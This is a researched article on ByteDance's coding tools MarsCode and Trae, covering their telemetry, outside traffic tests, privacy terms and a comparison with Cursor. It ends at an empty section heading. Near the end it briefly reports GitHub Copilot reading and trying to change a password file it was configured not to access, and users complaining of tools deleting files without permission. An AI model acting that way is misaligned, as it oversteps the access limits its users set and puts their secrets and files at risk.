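# ByteDance's coding tools MarsCode and Trae: data collection, the ban on rival tools and competition with Cursor

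## What MarsCode and Trae are

MarsCode and Trae are tools from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, that use a language model to help people write software. MarsCode appeared in 2024 and Trae, in effect its successor, in January 2025. Outside China, Trae attracted developers by offering free access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It was criticized after outside testers measured how much data it sends to ByteDance.

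Programmers do most of their work in an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for writing, running and debugging code. An AI IDE has a built-in language model that can answer questions about a project, complete a half-written line or make a change across several files. Many developers use Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), whose source code anyone can copy and change. A company that wants to add its own model to VS Code can write an extension, a small add-on that runs inside Microsoft's program. It can also modify the source code and release the result as a separate product, called a fork. Trae and its best-known American competitor, Cursor, are both VS Code forks. The maker of a fork controls the whole program, including what data it sends back to the maker.

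### The path of one request

Suppose a developer opens a web shop's code in an AI IDE and asks why the checkout page charges some customers twice. The model has never seen this code, so the editor must first gather context, meaning the pieces of code the model needs to answer. According to *What is Context in Trae?*, an unofficial copy of Trae's documentation, the assistant automatically receives the content of the open file, and the developer can add a selected passage or other files by hand.

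But the fault may well be in a file that nobody has opened, so the tool keeps a codebase index, a searchable representation of the whole project. It cuts the code into pieces, and a small model turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar pieces get similar numbers. The tool also creates an embedding for the question and sends the closest pieces of code along with the question. In Trae, the developer types #Workspace to ask about the whole project, and the program finds the most relevant files. *Context Awareness*, from the documentation of Windsurf, another AI IDE, describes the same mix of open files and an index that covers unopened ones.

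Building the index can send code off a developer's machine before they have asked anything. Qoder, a comparable tool, uploads the necessary code files to the cloud, computes the vectors there and then destroys the files, according to its maker's *Codebase indexing*. Trae lets developers list files to exclude from both the index and the model's context, and recommends this for passwords, access keys and configuration files that contain secrets.

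Next the editor sends the question and the selected code to ByteDance's server, which passes them to a model. If the model is GPT-4o or Claude, a second company's system also processes the text. The developer doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, because ByteDance is their customer.

So some code has to leave the machine. A cloud model can only work on text that reaches it, and no privacy setting changes that, though a careful developer can keep the excerpts small. (A model that ran on the developer's own computer would avoid the problem, but neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models that Trae first offered, is available in that form.)

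The model returns its answer as text, which is hard to turn reliably into an edit. *MarsCode Agent* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from ByteDance's software engineering researchers, describes several methods that failed. When the researchers asked models for a standard list of changed lines, the models miscounted the lines. When they asked for the first and last line to replace, even GPT-4 often gave the wrong range, which left repeated or missing lines. Rewriting the whole file avoided these errors but was too expensive. They settled on having the model quote the old passage and write the new one beneath it. Conventional software then finds the passage in the file that most resembles the quotation, replaces it and corrects the indentation. A checker compares the file's errors before and after the edit. If there are new ones, they are sent back to the model for another attempt,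 which requires another request to the server.

Telemetry is sent separately from prompts. It is data about the device, the program and its use that software automatically sends to its maker, such as which version is running, which buttons people press and how long a session lasts. It often includes a machine ID, a lasting identifier for one computer, which lets the maker link that computer's activity over time. None of this helps a model find the double charge in the checkout page, so a tool could answer every question with telemetry switched off. It could also keep sending telemetry while the developer asks nothing. Trae inherited a telemetry toggle, an on/off setting, from VS Code. Even if the toggle worked perfectly, switching it off would not stop excerpts from being sent in prompts. Heavy traffic from an idle editor does not by itself show that code is leaving the computer.

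### From MarsCode to Trae

MarsCode launched internationally on 29 May 2024, according to *MarsCode* (2024), its entry on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software. The entry advertised a free cloud IDE and extensions, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. A cloud IDE runs in the browser and keeps the project on its maker's servers. The extensions worked in VS Code and JetBrains IDEs. A good part of the product was for building plug-ins for custom chatbots rather than for ordinary programming, and it included storage, testing and one-click deployment.

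MarsCode's introduction on the developer forum DEV described it as a startup "launched by a team of experienced tech enthusiasts" and did not mention ByteDance. Someone who knew the tool only from that post could not tell which company would hold their code, which matters with a cloud IDE because the company holds all of it.

A version for China, called Doubao MarsCode, followed on 27 June 2024. Doubao is the name of ByteDance's language models and its chatbot. (The datayuan notice *ByteDance releases "Bean bag MarsCode" intelligent development tool* translates the name literally.) The Chinese version was also free and came as a programming assistant and a cloud IDE. ByteDance thus offered tools with American models abroad and tools with its own models in China, and it kept this split when it built Trae.

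Trae's international edition came out in January 2025, with free use of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ByteDance distributes it through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG). Unlike the MarsCode cloud IDE, Trae is a program that people install, and the project is stored on their own disk, which raises the question of which parts of it leave the computer.

The China edition followed on 3 March 2025. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, listed its models as ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V3. The edition ran on Mac and Windows and had a builder mode, which creates an application from a user's plain-language description. The Standard's *ByteDance debuts AI software development tool in China* lists the same models and reports that the overseas edition came out before the Chinese New Year. The models in the two editions have since diverged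 further. DoNews' *Trae*, a dated list of news, records that ByteDance added its coding model Doubao-Seed-Code to the China edition in November 2025. The international edition no longer offers Claude.

SOLO mode launched on 21 July 2025. Until then, the developer wrote code and the model made suggestions. In SOLO mode, the user hands a whole task to an agent (a model that acts through tools, in many steps), which plans the order of the steps. DoNews' *实测新版TRAE* (2026), an analysis and hands-on test of the current product reprinted from the Chinese outlet 新立场, describes how the agent studies the project, generates code, calls tools, then runs the program and checks the result. The user reviews the work at the end. The agent also chooses which files to open, so the developer has less control over which code goes to the server than when asking a single question about a single file.

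ByteDance's researchers built two agents named after the products. MarsCode Agent, the subject of the 2024 paper, divides bug repair among six roles. A Searcher collects the relevant code and a Planner picks one of two routes. On the first, a Reproducer writes a script that triggers the fault, and a Programmer and a Tester pass fixes and error messages back and forth until the fault is gone. On the second, an Editor drafts several fixes without running anything, and a vote decides among them. *Trae Agent* (2025), a report by ByteDance's Trae Research group, focuses on choosing the best fix from several runs. Software discards duplicates and any fix that breaks previously passing tests, then a selector agent reads the project, runs new tests and votes several times on the remaining fixes. With three candidates per problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this method chose a correct fix for 66.4% of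 problems, compared with 61.3% for a random choice and 70% for a perfect one. The agents' headline scores, now out of date, were 34% for MarsCode Agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports, and 75.2% for Trae Agent in July 2025 on a separate set, SWE-bench Verified. ByteDance publishes Trae Agent as open-source Python code, and Ecosyste.ms' *Trae Agent*, a catalogue entry for that code, gives Trae's website as its homepage. But the agent is a different program from the Trae editor, so its scores don't measure how well the editor works for users.

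### Trae under Doubao

Shi Yang managed MarsCode and then Trae. According to *字节TRAE原负责人石扬离职* (申, 2026), a report on Shi's departure from ByteDance that relies on unnamed insiders, Trae was originally part of the company's engineering architecture department. By 2026 the Trae name covered two programs, TraeCode for software development and TraeWork for documents, data and other office tasks.

On 24 August 2026 ByteDance moved the Trae team and the team behind Coze, a tool for building agents, into the Doubao organisation. Both teams now report to Zhao Qi, who heads the Doubao product. ByteDance planned to combine TraeWork and Coze with Doubao's office features and keep Trae's IDE and command-line tool as Doubao's coding line. The next day it launched Doubao Work, an office agent tied to its workplace platform Feishu. ByteDance said the reorganisation was meant to coordinate products and technology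 better, and promised to preserve existing users' rights and services, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026).

The Trae name has survived the August merger, which some observers took for its end. *Trae / Trae Agent*, an entry in an index of coding agents, describes the merger as "winding down the standalone brand". That was a reasonable guess in August, since eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* also said the coding products would continue "under the Doubao brand".

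On 9 October ByteDance merged TraeWork and TraeCode into a single product called Trae. It has an Agent mode for handing out tasks across several projects and an IDE mode for detailed coding and debugging, according to TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026). The separate TraeWork service was to close on 23 October. For TraeCode users the upgrade started automatically and kept their chat histories and account data, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026). An article by 新立场, reprinted by DoNews, describes a developer who found that the program now opened in Agent mode and asked on Trae's forum for an option for people who only want the IDE.

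The merger left ByteDance with two products that do much of the same work. For the same article, 新立场 had Doubao Work and Trae each build a small dashboard for twelve invented pieces of staff feedback. Doubao Work finished in under four minutes and Trae in more than nineteen, and both dashboards passed an independent check of their functions. Trae spent some of its time testing the page in a browser, where it found and fixed a mistake. One toy project is weak evidence about speed and no evidence about software that a team maintains for months. Still, the test makes it harder to see why ByteDance keeps Trae for office tasks as well as for code.

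ByteDance is keeping the Trae brand for now. On 30 November it released version 2.0 of Trae's personal assistant for developers, which runs in the cloud instead of on the user's computer and takes instructions from a phone, as 快科技's *字节跳动TRAE宝2.0发布！开发者AI个人助理* (2026) reported. To work while the user's laptop is shut, the assistant presumably needs the project's files in the cloud too, which is much more data than the excerpts in a prompt. On 4 December, Coze announced that it will become "Trae Lite" on 11 December. Paid plans will be valid in both products, and Coze's Chinese website will move to a Trae address, according to IT之家's *字节“扣子”品牌12月11日起将升级为TRAE轻量版* (2026). The renaming suggests that ByteDance does not plan to retire the Trae brand soon.

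It is less clear how closely Trae accounts are tied to the rest of ByteDance. DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号*, a brief labelled as AI-written, reports that every Trae account would become a joint Doubao and Feishu account on 18 November. But in the December announcement, Trae accounts are still separate and Trae Lite users can choose whether to link one, so the brief is probably wrong or at least premature. The renaming of Coze concerns a Chinese service on Chinese web addresses, so it is strong evidence that the brand is growing in China but much weaker evidence about ByteDance's plans for the international edition.

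## Two outside tests of what Trae sends to ByteDance

Most of what outsiders know about Trae's traffic comes from two tests in 2025, one by a security firm and one by a developer working alone. Both found that Trae steadily sent telemetry to ByteDance, and the developer found that switching off the telemetry setting didn't stop it. Neither test showed Trae sending source code as telemetry, though the firm couldn't rule it out.

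### Unit 221B's analysis, March 2025

Unit 221B's *Unveiling Trae* covers version 1.0.10282 for macOS. The firm's researchers intercepted the program's internet traffic, took the program apart to identify its components, and watched it while it ran. They did not test the Windows version but expected its telemetry to be much the same.

Trae stayed connected to at least five ByteDance addresses. One server collected telemetry about the state of the program, its performance and the user's behaviour. Others registered the device, answered requests for configuration or delivered files. The telemetry requests carried the label "marscode_nativeide_us", so Trae was apparently still listed under MarsCode in ByteDance's systems. The researchers found three ByteDance components inside the program, one for reporting errors and performance, one for analysing user behaviour and one for registering devices.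 Trae also contacted a Microsoft telemetry server, which the researchers thought might be a leftover from VS Code.

Trae sent telemetry even when the editor was idle. Unit 221B says it did so about every 30 seconds, but the log it printed shows longer gaps. The log's five telemetry posts (uploads to the server) are roughly 34, 86, 60 and 60 seconds apart, an average of one a minute. Two of the connections closed about 30 seconds after a post, which may be where the figure comes from. The difference hardly matters for privacy, but it does matter to a company that copies the firm's suggested detection rule. That rule looks for at least three connections with gaps of 25 to 40 seconds, so the posts in the log would not trigger it.

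When Trae asked for its configuration, it also sent a machine ID in the form of a SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of fixed length that is very hard to reverse. The same input always gives the same string, so hashing a hardware serial number hides the number but still identifies the computer. Unit 221B reports that the ID survives reinstalling Trae. The firm writes in one passage that the ID "appears" to derive from hardware identifiers and states this as fact in another, but it doesn't say which hardware details are used.

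Another server controlled which features were turned on in Trae, so ByteDance could change how the program behaved without issuing a new version. The firm suggests that ByteDance could use this to target particular regions, users or workspaces, but it recorded only a request and a reply of 805 bytes, and no actual targeting. Many software makers use such switches to release features gradually. The switches also make testing harder, because Trae may behave differently for two people with the same version.

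The finding that sounds worst involves traffic that stayed on the user's machine. Trae passed the full text of every file the user opened to another part of the program, and passed it again after every edit. A second channel carried snapshots of complete files, and both channels carried the user's login token. Both used 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself.

This design has an ordinary explanation. The first channel used the Language Server Protocol, a standard way for an editor to give helper programs the text they need to complete code or spot errors. It also works without an internet connection. The firm printed one example of the snapshots, in which the file was empty before and full afterwards, with labels marking it as newly added and created by AI. That looks like the record an editor keeps of its model's changes so that the user can review or undo them. If so, the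 sample contains code the model had just written rather than code Trae collected from the user.

Prompts carry excerpts of code in any case, but it is unclear whether the telemetry also sent ByteDance the files that the helper programs handled. Unit 221B wrote that compression or encryption of the uploads made this hard to verify. Its printed log doesn't settle the matter, since it gives the size of the servers' replies but not of Trae's uploads. The firm's list of key findings nonetheless describes the file contents as "potentially transmitted to remote servers". The researchers inferred this possibility from seeing files move between parts of the program and seeing uploads that they couldn't fully read.

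They also found no data going to China. They located three of ByteDance's servers in the United States and one in Singapore, all on the network of Akamai, whose machines around the world pass traffic between its customers and their users. The Singapore location is a little doubtful, because that server's IP address is almost next to one that the firm places in the United States. These locations show where the data entered Akamai's network, not where ByteDance stored it or which of its employees could read it, so they don't establish whether any of Trae's data ends up in China.

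### The toggle test, July 2025

Unit 221B's analysis doesn't mention the telemetry toggle. Four months later, a developer called segfault22 reported switching off all telemetry in Trae's settings and seeing the traffic continue. segfault22 posted a summary, *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*, on the forum Hacker News on 27 July 2025. The developer published the full report on GitHub under the name segmentationf4u1t, with lists of processes, screenshots and captured requests.

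The developer had been comparing editors for a personal project, and first noticed how heavy Trae was. Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* gives the figures:

| Program | Processes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 9 | 0.9 GB |
| Cursor | 11 | 1.9 GB |
| Trae before version 2.0.2 | 33 | 5.7 GB |
| Trae 2.0.2 | 13 | 2.5 GB |

ByteDance acknowledged the problem when the developer reported it, and version 2.0.2 fixed most of it. The memory figures don't measure data collection, because a badly written program can use a lot of memory without sending any data, but several readers took them as a sign of spying.

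With telemetry off, Trae made about 500 calls to ByteDance's servers in seven minutes and sent roughly 26 MB, or about 71 calls a minute averaging 52 KB each. This rate isn't comparable to the one post a minute in Unit 221B's log. The firm timed posts to a single telemetry server while the editor sat idle, whereas the developer counted all the calls, in a much later version.

According to segfault22, switching telemetry off also made Trae send its batches of data more often. This became the most repeated claim from the test, but it has the weakest support. Neowin gives no count for a matching seven minutes with telemetry on, so the size of the increase is unknown. An editor's traffic also varies with what the user is doing, so a fair comparison would need the same work repeated several times with each setting.

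Neowin lists what the captured requests contained while telemetry was off:

- hardware specifications, the operating system and the processor architecture
- active time, session length and the features used
- response times and the program's use of memory and other resources
- a machine ID, a user ID and device fingerprints (combinations of details that single out one device)
- information about the project, and file paths in obfuscated form

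The developer's summary adds the user name, the programming language, the types of file in use and whether the editor's window was in front. Neither list includes source code. Unlike Unit 221B, this tester could read the payloads, so the lists are the best public evidence that the telemetry did not carry code. They aren't conclusive, because the average call was 52 KB, which is large for a handful of hardware details and timings. A call that size could hold about a thousand lines of code, but it could equally hold a long batch of usage events. Settling the question would require accounting for all 26 MB.

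Even without code, the data is not anonymous, because it includes a user name and a lasting machine ID. Nor is it aggregated, though one commenter who defended Trae described telemetry in general as both. Another commenter pointed out that ByteDance could in principle identify a user by matching edit times and file names against public changes to open-source projects. The same commenter doubted that the company was doing this, and nobody has produced evidence that it was.

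### The restart dispute and ByteDance's reply

A Hacker News commenter noticed a possible flaw in the screen recording the developer had published. Each time the developer changed a telemetry setting, Trae showed a restart prompt, and the developer pressed "cancel". Later in the recording they closed the window and reopened the program, but it wasn't clear that this restarted every part of it. A second commenter wrote that ignoring the restart would invalidate the central claim. The developer, segfault22, replied, "Tested both ways, telemetry stays the same", and explained that they had cancelled the prompt to turn off both telemetry options before restarting.

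That reply is only an assertion, and the objection would be serious if the recording were the only evidence. But a later statement from ByteDance makes the objection largely irrelevant. On 30 July the company told a reporter that it had changed the text beside the toggle, according to Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code*. The new text limits the toggle to telemetry collected through the VS Code framework and adds, "Telemetry data collection via other Trae tools remains unaffected by this toggle." So even a proper restart would not have stopped all the traffic.

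The explanation fits Unit 221B's finding in March that Trae contained ByteDance's own telemetry components on top of whatever it had inherited from VS Code. An inherited switch would naturally control only the inherited part, so an oversight is more likely than the deliberate trick some commenters had suspected. The old label was still misleading, because a user who turns off telemetry in a program's settings will assume that its maker stops receiving it, and Trae's users had no reason to think that the setting covered only one layer of the software.

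ByteDance thus conceded the developer's main point, that Trae keeps collecting telemetry with the toggle off. The new label is accurate, but it gave users no way to stop the remaining telemetry. Privacy Mode, a separate setting that limits telemetry, came later. Windows Central asked which "other Trae tools" were still sending data, but its article gives no answer. ByteDance's reply, as reported in the article, also doesn't explain why the traffic would have increased with the toggle off or what made up the 26 MB.

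In China, the Trae team said that the data it collected did not involve privacy and that it would improve the telemetry function, according to a one-line summary in DoNews. The privacy claim is hard to reconcile with the user names and machine IDs in the captured requests, unless the team meant only that the data contained no code or chats.

### The Discord muting

The developer also accused ByteDance of censorship. After they raised the findings on Trae's official server on Discord, a chat service, their posts disappeared and they could not post there for seven days. They concluded that the word "track" set off an automatic ban, and Neowin repeated the claim.

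The developer later corrected the claim. Windows Central reports that they traced the muting to the word "tokens", which the server's filter blocked to keep out cryptocurrency advertising. Trae users on Hacker News gave the same account, and one said the filter had muted even the community's moderators. The filter was clumsy for an AI product, since "token" is also the usual word for the units of text that a language model processes. But an automatic spam filter is a much better explanation than a ban on discussing privacy. The mistake counts a little against the developer, who had presented a guess about the filter as a finding. It doesn't affect the evidence from the captured traffic, which anyone with the same version could have checked.

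### Whether this is normal for the industry

Other commenters didn't dispute the results but questioned whether they mattered. One saw nothing intrusive in the list of fields, and another called such collection "industry standard". A third asked how a company could prevent abuse of a free service without identifying devices. This last point has some merit, because ByteDance was paying for American models that anyone could use, and a machine ID makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. That would justify sending an identifier with requests to the model, but not recording how long the editor's window was in front.

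Neither test shows how Trae compares with its rivals. Unit 221B described the techniques as common in free AI tools but published no measurements of another editor, and Neowin gives Cursor's memory use but not its traffic. The better reply in the Hacker News discussion was that the amount of data mattered less than whether the telemetry switch worked. People can accept or refuse telemetry only if they know about it and the setting does what its label suggests.

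A more serious case emerged in September 2026. *智谱回应AI编程工具ZCode隐私争议* (宋, 2026) reports that several users of ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Zhipu, said it was silently uploading their development data to a third party's cloud servers. The data included the whole history of a project, which can contain access keys. *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (投中网, 2026) reports that a technical blogger took the program apart and found that, once a user had logged in, it packed more than 42,000 files into an encrypted 313 MB archive and uploaded it in the background. Over 80% of the files were records of the project's past changes. Only Zhipu held the key to the archive, and the switch in the program's settings did not stop the upload. Zhipu apologised, said the feature had been on by default, and promised to publish the code and bring in outside reviewers.

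Neither Trae test found anything of this kind. In both cases a switch did less than users expected, but ZCode uploaded the projects themselves. The blogger identified a particular archive that left the machine, along with its size and contents. Nobody has published such direct evidence about Trae's telemetry.

### Later reports and later versions

The press coverage can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. Neowin's article summarised the GitHub report. Windows Central added one observation, that the latest Trae still used significantly more memory than VS Code with the same files open. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has an entry on Trae in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *ByteDance AI Coding Tool Trae IDE Secretly Collects User Data Despite Opt-Outs* (2025), is labelled "AI generated" and carries a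 notice that it does not represent the OECD's views, though some readers may take it for an official finding. It summarises the accusation as it stood on 28 July, two days before ByteDance's reply, and involved no new test.

No one appears to have published a repeat of either test on a 2026 version, and the program has changed a great deal. According to 凤凰网科技, users of the Trae that ByteDance released in October 2026 can start a task on a computer, follow it and add instructions from a phone, then return to the desktop. The program also gathers code changes, documents, images and videos in one place for later use. Following a task from a phone presumably means sending ByteDance more about the project than the 2025 versions did. ByteDance released the new version in batches, so for a while two users with the current Trae could have had quite different programs. The figure of 500 calls in seven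 minutes therefore describes a program that few people still use, and today's number could be higher or lower.

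## What ByteDance says it does with code and chats

A traffic test can show what data leaves a developer's computer, but not what ByteDance does with it afterwards. The main evidence for that is the company's own privacy policy, terms of service and FAQ post. These apply to the international edition, not the China edition, which has separate terms.

Trae's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is dated 27 February, and the same version was still on Trae's website that December. It predates SOLO mode and the cloud-based personal assistant, so it describes a simpler product than today's Trae. According to the policy, a project's files stay on the user's disk, except that Trae uploads them "temporarily" to build the codebase index. ByteDance's servers compute the embeddings and then permanently delete the plain text. The company keeps the embeddings and "associated metadata", which it doesn't define. An index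 has to record which file each embedding came from, so the metadata probably includes file paths in some form.

Keeping only embeddings is safer than keeping source code, but the embeddings may still reveal some of what the code contained. An account of Cursor's index, which also stores embeddings, reminded the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) of a paper on this risk. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reconstructed short passages of ordinary text from embeddings alone. Code may be harder or easier to recover than ordinary text, but someone who obtained Trae's stored embeddings could well learn something about a project after ByteDance had deleted the code.

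Chats get less protection. ByteDance collects the model's answers and whatever the user chooses to enter in the chat, including code. It keeps chat input, which it classes as "User Content", for as long as the user has an account. But users don't choose everything that goes into a chat, because Trae also adds code to their questions automatically.

On paper, Trae collects less than its predecessor, MarsCode. In MarsCode's *Privacy Policy* (2024), ByteDance listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical information it gathered and said it might infer a user's attributes from their content. Trae's policy mentions neither.

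### Whether chats train models

ByteDance has made conflicting public statements about training. On Product Hunt, the Trae team wrote in reply to a privacy question that Trae "doesn't train any AI models" and doesn't store or use user data for training. The undated reply was still on the page in September 2025. ByteDance's privacy policy lists "training and improving our technology" as one of its purposes. In August 2025, Trae told users in a post, *Understanding Trae's Data Practices*, that it may store their chats and related code snippets and use them for model training unless they turn on Privacy Mode. Trae's *Terms of Service*, dated 21 August 2025, also let ByteDance use a customer's content to "train our models".

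The Product Hunt reply and the August post may conflict only because ByteDance changed course between them. When Trae launched abroad, it ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the team's statement that it trained none of its own could have been true at the time. If so, the team left an outdated promise where prospective users would read it. The August documents also permit ByteDance to train on chats, but they don't show that it has done so.

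The reply is harder to reconcile with the February policy, which the team cited as reflecting the commitment but which contains no promise not to train. The policy's word "technology" is vague and could equally mean a spam filter or a language model. MarsCode's policy was clearer because it added "such as our machine learning models and algorithms", words that ByteDance dropped for Trae. Perhaps it meant to narrow the purpose, but the shorter phrase still covers models. The reply was also only about Trae. ByteDance builds its own models, including one for programming, and the policy allows other companies in the group to process user data for research and development on behalf of Trae's Singapore company. Another part of ByteDance might therefore have trained models on the data even if Trae's team did not.

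A change over time doesn't explain the conflict for European users. For people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the policy includes a table of the data ByteDance uses for each purpose. The row on training and improving its technology leaves out User Content, and these regional terms take priority over the policy's main text. The August post makes no exception for Europe, and ByteDance left the policy unchanged for more than three months after publishing the post. A European user could reasonably argue that ByteDance had given no legal basis for training on what they typed.

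The European exclusion is narrower than it looks, though, because the training row also includes "Usage Information", which ByteDance defines to include the model's output. An answer about a faulty checkout page will usually quote or rewrite the page's code. Elsewhere the table lists "AI Information", which the policy never defines. If ByteDance meant that category to cover model output, the training row excludes output as well. ByteDance cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for the processing in that row, so European users have a right to object to it.

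### One private file, with Privacy Mode on and off

Suppose the web shop has a file with its discount formula, which the owner wants to keep secret. The developer opens the project in Trae, lets Trae index it and asks about the formula.

| Where the file goes | Privacy Mode off | Privacy Mode on | What ByteDance leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Trae uploads the file, makes embeddings and deletes the plain text | Apparently the same | What the metadata contains, and whether removing the project also removes its embeddings |
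| Chat | Trae sends excerpts to the model, and may store them and train on them | Trae still sends excerpts, but the user has opted out of training, analytics and product improvement | Whether ByteDance still stores the chat, and what happens to chats from before the switch |
| Telemetry | Trae sends data for basic functions, performance monitoring, analytics and product improvement | Trae sends data only for basic functions and performance monitoring | Which fields belong to which purpose, and whether they include file names |

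Privacy Mode is off by default, so the left-hand settings apply unless the user turns it on. In its terms, ByteDance promises to use "Your Codebase" only for embeddings. Under the default settings, however, once the editor attaches a passage of that code to a question, the passage becomes one of the "related code snippets" that ByteDance may use for training. The files a developer is working on are the most likely to end up in chats, so the promise mostly protects files that nobody asks about.

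The wording on storage is also unclear. In the August post, Trae tells users that it may store chats and use them for various purposes, then adds that they can opt out. This could mean that Privacy Mode stops both storage and use, or only use. The February policy, under which User Content is kept for the life of the account, doesn't mention Privacy Mode.

The categories roughly indicate which telemetry should stop when Privacy Mode is on. Among the fields that segfault22 captured in July 2025, active time and the list of features used look like analytics, so they should stop. Response times and memory use fit performance monitoring, and the machine ID and user ID could fit either category. Someone could check this by capturing the traffic again in both modes, but the terms forbid reverse engineering the service, a common clause that makes close inspection legally riskier.

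A developer can protect the discount formula more directly by putting its file on Trae's exclusion list, called Ignore Files. According to Trae's guide, users can enter single files, whole folders or patterns, such as one that matches every settings file in a folder of secrets. It makes sense to add the file before Trae builds the index, because the guide doesn't cover whether adding it later deletes its existing embeddings. The list doesn't protect the formula if a developer pastes it into the chat.

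Agents may also be a weak point. In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) configured GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, not to access a file containing passwords and keys. After two rounds of debugging a database connection, Copilot read the file and tried to change it. Copilot is a different tool, but Trae's SOLO agent also selects which files to open.

### Who can reach the data

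ByteDance stores Trae's data in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, according to the privacy policy. The policy also lets companies in ByteDance's group process user data for storage, security, analytics, research, customer support and content moderation. In the European terms, ByteDance says group companies outside the user's region may get "limited remote access" where necessary and with approval, but it doesn't name those companies or their countries. China isn't on the list of storage locations, but the policy doesn't rule out access from there. The terms of service also let ByteDance review content, automatically or manually, when it investigates a suspected breach.

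ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies lawfully seek data for national security or criminal investigations. It is less clear how far these duties extend to data that a Singapore subsidiary keeps in the United States or Malaysia. But if engineers in Beijing can open the data remotely, an order to the parent company could be enough to obtain it, wherever it is stored.

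ByteDance reserves the right to share data with "any competent law enforcement body, regulatory or government agency" when it believes the law requires this. The clause isn't limited to particular countries. Such clauses are normal, and Cursor has one too, but a Chinese company has less chance of contesting a demand from its own security services in an independent court. Neither the laws nor the policy is evidence that anyone in China has read a Trae user's code.

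### How Cursor's terms compare

Much of what worries people about Trae also appears in Cursor's terms. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that Cursor uploads code in small pieces to compute embeddings, discards the plain text and may keep the embeddings with file names and other metadata. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* describes the stored metadata as obfuscated file paths and line numbers. It also says nobody can turn embeddings back into source code, which is too confident given the research Willison pointed to.

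Cursor may store and train on prompts, code snippets, editor actions and "codebase data" when its Privacy Mode is off. Its terms on codebase data are broader than Trae's, because ByteDance promises to use the codebase only for embeddings, whether Trae's privacy mode is on or off. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, found the same Cursor wording in the version of 3 September 2026. It also reported that an August edit had removed the explanation of what happens to plain-text code and metadata during indexing. But its summary of the September version still mentions stored file names and hashes, so the reported removal is at least partly doubtful.

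Cursor's documents are also inconsistent. The company says in its *Privacy Policy* that it doesn't train on users' inputs unless they have explicitly agreed, reported the inputs to Cursor or triggered a security review. The overview only requires Privacy Mode to be off, which is less strict unless Cursor treats that setting as explicit agreement.

The clearest advantage of Cursor's terms over Trae's is that they limit what the companies running the models do with users' code. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor relies on zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers neither store the user's code nor train on it. Providers may still keep prompts that their abuse detectors flag. Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* also excludes customers who use their own accounts with a provider, and some models that require retention. Those models stay off until an administrator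 approves them. Trae makes no comparable promise in its policy, its terms or the August post. Under its terms, third-party model providers process the user's data according to their own rules. Trae's Privacy Mode therefore limits what ByteDance does with a chat, but gives the user no assurance about what the model provider does with it.

Cursor also turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams and lets an administrator stop members from turning it off. Otherwise, an employer couldn't be sure that every developer had changed the setting. Trae is more explicit about telemetry. It tells users which purposes Privacy Mode rules out, whereas Cursor lists device, log and usage data in its policy but doesn't explain how the mode affects them.

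Like Trae's, Cursor's policy allows it to share personal data within its corporate group, including with any company that controls it. That now includes SpaceX, a much larger business with interests in AI. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) confirms the acquisition. Trae differs from Cursor in that its parent is in Beijing and it makes no written promise about model providers.

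### Complaints and scores across the industry

Akhond and colleagues also looked at how often developers complain about such things. They downloaded 15.4 million posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums, covering January 2023 to March 2026, and had a language model pick out posts about security or privacy in AI coding tools. It flagged 3,801. Two of the researchers read them all, and the team kept 446. The hand-checking was necessary because only 21 of a sample of 100 flagged posts were relevant. The model seemed to miss very little, since the researchers found no relevant posts among 300 it had rejected.

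Of the 446 posts, 194 concerned privacy. Of those, 45.9% complained about a lack of transparency, such as vague policies or data collection that was on by default, and 3.1% (about six posts) concerned "uncontrolled telemetry". One of the six described Trae connecting to more than five ByteDance domains even while idle. That post closely resembles an analysis Unit 221B published in March 2025 and may be repeating it. The researchers did not measure Trae's traffic themselves.

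Uncontrolled telemetry could be common despite the small number, since most users would never notice it. Reddit users report what they can see, and 28.3% of the 297 posts on security described a tool deleting files or directories without permission. Post counts for individual products are also a poor guide to their safety. Cursor came up in 130 posts, more than any other tool, but the researchers attribute this partly to its popularity.

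*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) scored five assistants on 14 criteria, using policies, contracts, technical documentation and outside evidence from mid-2025. A legal expert and a data protection officer set the weights, giving technical safeguards 42.5% of the total. Google's Gemini came first with 89 points out of 100, and OpenAI's models came last with 68. The study did not include Trae or Cursor, but their terms share several of the faults it found. Four of the five companies trained on ordinary users' data unless they opted out, and four left it to users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their prompts. ByteDance also leaves this to Trae's users, asking them in its privacy policy not to enter sensitive information in the chat.

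## The ban on Cursor inside ByteDance and the competition outside it

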